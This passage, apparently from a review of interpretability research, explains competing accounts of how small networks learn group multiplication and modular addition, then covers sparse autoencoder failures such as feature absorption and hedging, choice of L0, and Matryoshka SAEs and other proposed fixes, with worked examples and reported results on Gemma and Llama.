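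The evidence for the second step was weaker. Among the neurons assigned to the larger representation, ρ(*ab*) explained 11.3% of the variance, compared with 39.6% for ρ(*a*) and 37.1% for ρ(*b*). The removal experiment suggested that the network needs this small component, but Chughtai and colleagues didn't work out how the ReLU neurons would multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design and reached a different conclusion. Before the ReLU, a neuron adds a number computed from the left permutation to one computed from the right. Stander and colleagues plotted these numbers and found that they took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

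The three-item group shows how such a neuron can help. Suppose it tests whether *xy* sends item 3 to place 1:

- The permutation *y* sends item 3 to some place, and *x* moves the contents of some place to place 1. The product sends 3 to 1 exactly when these are the same place.
- Let places 1, 2 and 3 have the values −1, 0 and 1. The neuron takes the value of the place that *x* empties into place 1 and subtracts the value of the place where *y* puts item 3.
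- If the result is zero, the places match. If it isn't, the output layer can rule out every permutation that sends 3 to 1.

The neuron's output depends only on which coset each permutation belongs to. A single ReLU neuron outputs zero for mismatches that give a negative number, but a second neuron with the signs reversed detects them, because ReLU(*s*) + ReLU(−*s*) = |*s*|. For five items, 25 such tests are enough to identify any permutation.

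The coset account also explains why the logits resemble characters. In the three-item group, the number of items that *ab* and *c* send to the same place is 3 if *c* is correct and 1 or 0 if it isn't. Subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the characters of the triangle representation. Both accounts therefore predict the same pattern in the logits, so the 84.8% fit isn't evidence for one over the other.

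Other results fitted only the coset account. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 on permutations of six items, most neurons hardly varied within the cosets of some subgroup, which the matrix account doesn't predict. Stander and colleagues also couldn't find the matrix lookup tables or the matrix multiplication, except in a one-dimensional representation where each matrix is 1 or −1.

Their interventions gave similar support. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, consistent with the cancellation in the example. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets each neuron detect mismatches in both directions, lowered the average loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³.

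### Proofs as a test of an explanation

These interventions were not enough to establish the coset account. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network for which that account could not be correct, and the results went in the same direction. They argue that both earlier accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't explain in enough detail how the neurons work together.

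Wu and colleagues combine the two accounts. Their explanation uses what they call ρ-sets, which are finite sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange. The three corners of the triangle form one such set. Applying a permutation's matrix to corner 3 moves it to a corner that depends only on where the permutation sends item 3. A neuron that measures the moved corner's position along a fixed direction therefore uses matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have this form.

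They also claim that, across a whole circuit, the network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set and that all of these neurons use the same fixed direction. This explains why networks in the earlier results learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, even though Chughtai and colleagues considered them similarly complex. The smallest ρ-set for the more frequently learned representation has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest for the other has 10, so it needs 100.

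To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights:

1. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds how far the idealized network's correct logit is above every wrong one.
3. It calculates the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones.
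4. It counts an input as correct if the lead is larger than the possible difference.

For example, if the correct answer leads by 10 in the idealized network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the reduction could be as large as 12, the program guarantees nothing. Running every input would also establish the accuracy, but it takes no understanding of the network. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy with less computation. The ρ-set account saves computation because every input pair has the same lead in its idealized network, so the program only has to check one.

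On 100 networks trained on S₅, running every input took an average of 2.20 seconds and gave an accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. It guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for about half. A program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

The guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to make choices when they turned an informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that some of those choices may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because a wrong explanation can't inflate it.

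When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't have the proposed circuit. In some, the fixed direction varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. All of these networks still had the neuron-level properties that the two earlier accounts describe, so without the proofs the researchers might have assumed they understood the networks.

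### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm based on cosets. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions under which a number's remainders determine it. For example, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 determine a number modulo 12. A number with remainder 0 on division by 3 is in the coset {0, 3, 6, 9}, and a number with remainder 3 on division by 4 is in the coset {3, 7, 11}, so a number with both remainders must be 3.

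A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets of this kind, so McCracken and colleagues propose approximate ones. A neuron with a given frequency is active on an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the correct answer is where the approximate cosets overlap. The team proves that random frequencies are enough to give the correct answer the highest score by a reasonable margin if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained clock, pizza and MLP networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

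McCracken and colleagues also replaced first-layer neurons with simple waves in *a* and *b*, and accuracy held up across a wide range of training settings. Networks trained modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, also tended to use frequencies that produce them. These results support the shared description, but that description is loose. They compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, so a network could fit it using either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

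Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenge the distinction between clocks and pizzas. They downloaded a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and looked at the inputs to its neurons, one frequency at a time. A clock should produce a circle, with all pairs of numbers that have the same sum at the same point. They found a filled disc, the shape that a pizza's midpoints make. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance.

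They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most strongly. The distributions for networks with ordinary and constant attention differed by only 0.0237, on a measure where 0 means identical. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their theory allows one other shape, a torus, which is the surface of a doughnut. If a network receives *a* and *b* through separate weights, it can keep the two angles separate, and the neurons' inputs then form a torus. The disc is a flattened projection of this torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found tori in MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side.

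Researchers still use Zhong and colleagues' measurements. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its networks, well within the clock's range. But those networks have separate weights for the two numbers, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would expect such networks to form a torus. A high score means that the correct answer's logit hardly depends on *a* − *b*, and apparently more than one internal shape can produce that.

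Recent theory points more toward the pizza, at least in networks that add their inputs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that each neuron in such a network has one frequency, and that its output wave is shifted by twice as much as its input wave. Within each frequency, the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so errors cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons. For neurons that square their input, which He and colleagues use in their theory, averaging over evenly spread shifts gives a logit proportional to

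½ cos w(a + b − c) + ¼ cos w(2a − c) + ¼ cos w(2b − c)

Summed over all frequencies, this expression has a peak at the correct answer and false peaks half as high at 2*a* and 2*b*, so the network still gets the right answer. The expression also simplifies to cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos w(a + b − c), which is the pizza formula with the distance factor squared.

The spread of shifts may not have to be carefully arranged. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random shifts can add correctly modulo an odd prime, with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. This is a result about what such neurons can compute, unlike He and colleagues' measurements of what training produces.

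The dispute over modular addition is mostly settled at the level of neurons. Researchers agree that individual neurons respond in single-frequency waves, and the disc is better supported than the clock's circle for the first layer of the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared. Whether the remaining differences in the outputs make two algorithms or one depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. Some factual questions also remain open. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings makes an MLP use far fewer frequencies, and nobody in this debate has explained the many networks without circular embeddings.

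The dispute about permutations is less settled. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets appear in networks trained on any group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of learned frequencies to general finite groups, where irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. This supports the role of irreducible representations in Chughtai and colleagues' account, but ρ-sets use them too, so it doesn't show that networks multiply the matrices. Wu and colleagues' circuit is the best-tested explanation so far, but it covers only about half of the S₅ networks they trained.

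## First-letter features in Gemma's sparse autoencoders

Unlike with modular addition, researchers can't test an explanation of a language model on every possible input, but they can check individual properties that are easy to label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the first letter of a word, which researchers can label automatically for the whole vocabulary. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words with no visible spelling, so it has to learn that the token "short" begins with S.

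Chanin and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the model's activations. They gave the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word. They recorded the residual stream at the new word and looked for latents whose directions were close to that of a supervised probe for its first letter. For each letter, one or two latents were clearly closer to the probe's direction than the rest.

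### A latent that misses "short"

In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It detects S-words with an F1 score of 0.81, which combines precision (the share of its activations that are on S-words) and recall (the share of S-words that activate it). A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate this latent would see little wrong with the label. But the latent doesn't activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe correctly identifies its first letter.

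Another latent, 1085, seems to represent a single word, as it is active on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction also has a small component along the S probe's direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.12 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. However, latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

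Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the S component of latent 1085, the "short" latent. Setting the latent to zero reduced the model's preference for S over other letters by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they first removed the S component from the latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared, so the latent was supplying the information that "short" starts with S. They call this feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

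The same problem may explain the mixed results of another experiment. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter the model gave for a word by switching off the main latent for the correct letter and switching on the one for another letter. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. If a word's own latent has absorbed its first letter, switching off the main latent for that letter won't remove the information.

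### Splitting and absorption

Absorption is related to feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. In splitting, a latent from a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one, as when "mathematics" divides into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found an example in a layer 0 SAE, where one latent responds to tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another to those starting with uppercase "L".

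A researcher can easily recognize and combine those two latents, so Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem. But in *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting wastes space in the dictionary and hides the broader concept that the model actually uses.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and still looks like "starts with S", but it has exceptions that its label does not indicate. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that a shared direction such as "fruit" replaces the directions for particular fruits.

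### Why training prefers the absorbed code

Suppose "short" has a general feature, starting with S, and a specific feature, being the word "short". Both have size 1, and their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation for "short" is then (1, 1), and the activation for an S-word without a latent of its own is (1, 0). An SAE with two latents can represent both words in either of these ways:

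| | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "short" latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

In the absorbed code, the encoder computes the S latent with a weight of 1 on the "starts with S" feature and −1 on the "short" feature. The latent's strength is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 on other S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

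The penalties are the same as in the sidewalktree example, but there the merged latent was added to the dictionary, while here both codes use two latents. The absorbed dictionary has no pure direction for "short", but its reconstruction is still perfect because "short" always starts with S. Its penalty is also lower, so training pushes toward the wrong decomposition.

Training can also get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues vary the degree of absorption, δ, from 0 to 1 and prove that reconstruction stays perfect throughout. In their proof, the penalty on a word with both features is 2 − δ. It falls to 1 instead of 1.41 because they let the absorbing latent's direction grow longer, whereas SAEs usually keep directions at unit length. Jin and colleagues derive a penalty for unit-length directions, which for two features of size 1 is

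(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The L1 penalty falls steadily from 2 to √2, so each small step toward absorption lowers the loss. Replacing it with TopK doesn't remove the incentive, because absorption frees one of the *k* active latents to represent something else.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause using artificial data with four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made the second feature occur only when the first did. The latent for the second feature absorbed the first, while the SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly. A BatchTopK SAE showed the same pattern on a slightly larger artificial dataset.

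Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's size varied between inputs, one latent could no longer represent both features exactly, so the general latent stayed weakly active as a correction. Its strength was 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were present at size 1. Some absorption occurred even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

The hypothesis class contains the faithful code, which is an SAE of the same form and size as the absorbed one. The SAE learned the wrong features because the training objective favored them.

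### Detecting absorption

Chanin and colleagues' procedure compares the SAE with a supervised probe:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and keep the rest for testing. The probe is the reference for whether an activation contains the first-letter information.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for the letter using *k*-sparse probing, which trains a classifier that can use only *k* latents. If going from *k* to *k* + 1 raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, treat the added latent as part of a split.
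3. Find the false negatives, which are the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but where all the main latents are inactive.
4. On each of these tokens, estimate how much switching off each latent would reduce the correct letter's logit relative to the average of the other letters. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
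5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly. This is the absorption rate.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S-tokens. If the main latents miss 150 of them and 60 of those pass the causal check, the absorption rate is 6%. The other 90 are still SAE errors, but they aren't counted as absorption.

Step 2 prevents the procedure from mistaking splitting for absorption, so an SAE with separate latents for "l" and "L" isn't penalized when only one of them is active. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while each later one added less than 0.01. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a fairly wide range of values would work about as well.

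The causal check makes each detected case convincing, but it also causes the test to miss some absorption. The test excludes cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first-letter information to the position where the model outputs its answer, so changing the original word's activation has little effect.

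Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, revised the test to cover these cases. SAEBench is a set of eight evaluations that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. Its absorption test replaces the causal check with a measurement of where the probe direction comes from in the reconstruction. If the main latents contribute an amount *M* along that direction and the absorbing latents contribute *A*, the token's score is

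A / (A + M)

If the main latents contribute 1 and other latents contribute 3, the token's score is 0.75. The final score is the average over the tokens the probe classifies correctly, with tokens without absorption counted as zero.

The new test works at every layer and includes partial absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses what the absorbing latent contributes. It is also much less strict because, with the default settings, any other latent with a positive component along the probe direction can count, however small. Some of the score could come from chance overlap between unrelated directions, so the new test is best read as a generous estimate of absorption and the earlier test as a conservative one.

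### Rates by width and sparsity

Every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption. These included all the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents at the layers where the test works, as well as SAEs they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern by layer.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends with the revised test. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and kept getting worse in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million. This fits the explanation above, since a larger dictionary has room for more word-specific latents that can absorb a letter. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report a high absorption rate, 0.49, for a BatchTopK SAE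 with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

Allowing more active latents reduces absorption but causes other errors. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 tend to have high precision and low recall, as absorption would produce. At a high L0, the latents catch more of the right words but also respond to many wrong ones. Average F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though the best value varied by letter. No SAE matched the supervised probe at any setting, so researchers can't fix the problem just by tuning L0.

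### Concepts without labels

This method only finds absorption of concepts that researchers can already label. It needs a probe to identify the inputs on which the latent should have activated, and the original version also needs a prompt that reliably makes the model give a one-token answer. First letters meet both requirements unusually well. For a concept such as deception, researchers would need reliable examples of every form it takes, including those on which the latent fails to activate. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labeled concepts cover only a small part of what a language model represents.

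This matters most when researchers want to use an SAE for monitoring. If a latent for deceptive behavior had an exception like the one for "short", the examples that activate it most strongly would still look right. The cases it missed would not be among those examples, and without labels a researcher wouldn't know to look for them. When good labels exist, a probe trained on them may already be a better detector than the latent, as it was for first letters.

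Some clues don't need labels. In the worked example, the S latent's encoder has a negative weight on the "short" feature, but its decoder direction has no such component. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this kind of mismatch, although they warn that it can have other causes.

Comparing SAEs of different sizes can also help. Bussmann and colleagues did this with a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. Such comparisons can show which latents to examine, but a person still has to judge whether the broader latent was the right one.

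### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed an SAE that makes absorption costly. They named it after Matryoshka dolls, because it contains several dictionaries nested inside one another. In their main experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest dictionary was the first 2,048 latents, the next was the first 6,144, and the others had 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each had to reconstruct the activation by itself. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss was

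‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest dictionary and x̂₅ uses all the latents. The smaller dictionaries have to cover as much as possible with few latents, so they tend to learn general features and leave specific ones to the later latents.

Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in the largest. With the faithful code, the smallest dictionary reconstructs the activation (1, 1) as (1, 0), leaving a squared error of 1. With the absorbed code, the S latent is inactive, so the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The absorbed code adds the same extra error in every dictionary that contains the S latent but not the "short" latent. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly with either code, but the smaller ones now have a lower reconstruction error with the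 faithful code.

The improvement was large. These are the results for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores of the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared, and their scores declined only slightly as the dictionary grew. At the higher L0 values, their reconstructions preserved Gemma's predictions about as well as other designs' reconstructions did, which suggests that the two percentage points of variance they lost aren't very important for those predictions. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

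Researchers judging by explained variance alone would have chosen the BatchTopK SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found more generally that gains in reconstruction at a given sparsity did not predict performance on other tests.

However, the nested loss does not discourage absorption between the S latent and the "short" latent if both are among the first 2,048, because every nested dictionary then contains both. The smaller dictionaries may also mix correlated features, a problem that *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes in narrow SAEs.

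### Repairs from 2026

Several newer methods try to reduce absorption further. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training data. Before running the language model, they replace each token with "..." with a probability of 30%, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. The aim is to break up patterns of features that usually occur together. They applied this to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B and measured these absorption rates:

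| L0 | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.2% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 160 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Masking helped the two sparsest SAEs and slightly hurt the others. On the smaller model Pythia-160M, it reduced absorption at all four settings. At an L0 of 20, for example, absorption fell from 13.9% to 11.5%, and explained variance fell from 72.2% to 71.3%. Masking half the tokens reduced absorption to 10.4% but lowered explained variance to 69.5%.

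The reason for the improvement is unclear. Masking can change the words around "short", but "short" still always starts with S, so the incentive in the worked example should remain.

Some of these differences may also be noise, since Narayanaswamy and colleagues report only one score for each setting. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and found that only 7 of 34 SAEBench measures reliably distinguished them. He left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific failure, so its noise level remains uncertain. A drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is probably too large to be noise, but a change of one or two percentage points could be noise.

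Jin and colleagues address the incentive more directly by adding a penalty that compares activations across a batch of inputs. For each latent, they square its strengths across the batch, add them up and take the square root. Suppose a batch has five S-words, one of which is "short", and only "short" has its own latent:

- In the faithful code, the S latent is active at strength 1 on all five words and the "short" latent at strength 1 on one. The new penalty is √5 + 1, or about 3.24.
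- In the absorbed code, the S latent is active on four words and the "short" latent has strength √2 on the fifth. The new penalty is √4 + √2, or about 3.41.

In this batch, the ordinary L1 penalty is lower for the absorbed code (5.41) than for the faithful code (6), while the new penalty is lower for the faithful code. The new penalty's ranking depends on how common the general feature is. If "short" were the only S-word in the batch, the new penalty would also be lower for the absorbed code.

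Jin and colleagues derive a general condition under which their penalty discourages absorption. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they examined in SAEs with 65,536 latents. To avoid merging unrelated features, they apply the penalty to each latent and its nearest neighbor in the dictionary, and give it more weight when the two latents have similar directions. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

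*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) instead widens the hypothesis class by making each dictionary entry a group of several dimensions. The sparsity limit applies to the number of active groups, so using several dimensions within a group counts the same as using one. The method had less absorption than ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In comparisons with matched budgets on GPT-2, it also had less absorption for families of related concepts, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

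## Correlated features and the wrong number of active features

Absorption occurs when an SAE has separate latents for a general feature and a specific one. A different error can occur when the SAE has a latent for only one of them. In *Feature Hedging*, David Chanin and two colleagues show that an SAE with too few latents can lower its reconstruction error by mixing a missing feature into the latent for a correlated one, which they call hedging. They expect hedging in nearly all language-model SAEs, because even very large dictionaries seem to miss some features, and most features are correlated with others.

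They found the problem by planting known features in artificial activations.

### Hedging with one latent

Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has direction (0, 1), both with strength 1. Feature 1 occurs alone with probability *a* and together with feature 2 with probability *b*. Feature 2 never occurs alone. An SAE with one latent can't represent both, so ideally the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

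Now turn the latent toward feature 2 by an angle *t*, so that its direction is (cos t, sin t). The latent's best strength on an input is the activation's projection onto this direction, which is cos t for feature 1 alone and cos t + sin t for both features. The squared error is the activation's squared length minus the squared strength, so the SAE minimizes its average error by maximizing

a cos² t + b(cos t + sin t)²

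This equals a/2 + b + (a/2) cos 2t + b sin 2t. Setting the derivative to zero gives

tan 2t = 2b/a

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the best angle is about 17°. The average squared error is 0.10 for the true feature and 0.07 for the tilted latent, so training favors a direction that matches neither feature. If the two probabilities are swapped, the best angle is about 40°. As *a* approaches zero, the angle approaches 45°, the merged "sidewalktree" direction.

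The SAE could have learned the correct direction for feature 1, so this error is inside the hypothesis class. But unlike absorption, it comes from the reconstruction term of the loss. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix it here, because feature 2 only occurs when the latent is already active.

Chanin and his colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on two features that occurred together in different ways:

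| When feature 2 occurs | What the latent for feature 1 also contains | Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of feature 1 | Nothing | Not needed |
| Only with feature 1 | Some of feature 2 | Doesn't help |
| More often when feature 1 is present | Some of feature 2 | Can remove it |
| More often when feature 1 is absent | A negative amount of feature 2 | Doesn't help |

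When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, *a* was 0.2 and *b* was 0.05. The latent's similarity to feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity to feature 1, close to the 0.24 that the formula predicts. In the two correlated cases, where each feature could also occur alone, an SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly, so the one-latent SAEs had failed because they were too narrow.

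### Hedging in language models

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of missing features, the new latents should take over some of those parts, and the old decoder directions should change. They compared the result with a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents, then subtracted the movement expected along 64 random directions. They measured only the decoder because absorption mainly changes a general latent's encoder.

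On Gemma 2 2B, the old latents moved most in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. The movement was smaller in wider SAEs, but still above the random level at 65,536 latents. In one SAE, a new latent responded to CSS stylesheets. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link to stylesheets and other files.

This example fits the explanation well, but the random control is weak because random directions may matter much less for reconstructing the data than the directions the new latents have learned. Some of the extra movement could therefore have another cause.

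It is also harder to say what counts as an error in a real model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a claim about a recovered feature needs a reference to check it against. Planted features provide that reference. In a language model, a blended latent could be the SAE's mistake, or the model could use the blended direction.

### Too few active latents

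An SAE with enough latents can still blend features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise independent.

A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2.0 recovered all five features. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution but held its L0 at 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, in a way that depended on the correlation:

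- With a negative correlation, the latents for the other four features gained a negative component of the shared feature.
- With no correlation, the features stayed separate.
- With a positive correlation, the four latents gained a positive component.

The blending grew steadily as the correlation moved away from zero in either direction, within the tested range of −0.5 to 0.5. It also grew as L0 fell, and when L0 was below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features. The negative components are especially concerning because many topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

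They also prove that if some inputs have more active features than an SAE is allowed to use, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. The proof covers SAEs without offsets, where adding a small positive component of another feature always reduces the error, even if the two features are negatively correlated. It doesn't explain the negative components in the experiment, or why uncorrelated features stayed separate. The trained SAEs had offsets, which probably account for the difference.

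Training doesn't always reach the dictionary with the lowest loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on planted features, some of which occurred only when others did. In the two-feature version of this problem, merging the features gives the lowest loss. None of the 200 SAEs merged the features or recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical cosine similarity between a latent and its closest true feature was only 0.5–0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active.

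### Why the usual plot can favor the wrong dictionary

Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. If one design has lower error at the same L0, they usually consider it better.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with 50 planted features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with an SAE that had the correct directions and the same L0. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the correct one. The correct SAE has to leave out more than half of the active features on a typical input. The trained SAE can partly reconstruct the features it leaves out, because each active latent also contains pieces of features that often accompany it.

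On a plot of results below the true L0, a training method that found the true features would rank behind one that blended them. At an L0 of 5, blending affected every latent, while at 18, which is too high, many latents were still correct.

The same mismatch appears at a larger scale. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. Stronger correlations increased explained variance but slightly reduced how accurately the latents detected features. The SAE design with the highest explained variance, which chooses its latents one at a time, was among the worst at finding the true features. Every planted feature was a direction, so features of another form can't explain these failures.

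### Choosing L0 without knowing the features

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose comparing the latents with each other. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their directions should overlap. The signal is the average overlap across all pairs of decoder directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

Suppose two latents should be perpendicular, but each has a component of 0.3 along the same third feature. The cosine similarity between them is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. A researcher can train SAEs at several L0 values and look for the one where *c*, the average absolute cosine similarity between latents, is lowest.

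In the 50-feature data, *c* was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This minimum was still roughly correct when the features had only 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap. For an SAE with only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. The best L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary.

The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama, *c* had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply when L0 was too low but was almost flat over a wide range of higher values. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of around 200, where performance on a *k*-sparse probing benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks also peaked.

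Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma is about 200–250. Most of the public SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, had an L0 below 100. Those SAEs cover various models, layers and dictionary sizes, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to all of them. It also doesn't apply directly to Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. In the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google recommends SAEs with a target L0 of 30–60 for most tasks.

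The evidence that an L0 is too low is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the signal mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, alongside other tests. Using the signal also means assuming that the true directions are nearly perpendicular. If related features naturally have similar directions, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

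The classification benchmark is an imperfect check too. In the first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, F1 scores were highest at an L0 of 100 or less. A later audit by Chanin may explain the difference. On planted features, classification benchmarks of this kind tracked the match between an SAE's directions and the true ones more closely than they tracked how accurately its latents detected features. The probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so weak activity on the wrong inputs doesn't lower the score. In most SAE designs, the directions still matched well at a high L0, but detection got worse. A researcher who wants accurate directions may therefore need a higher L0 than one who wants accurate detectors.

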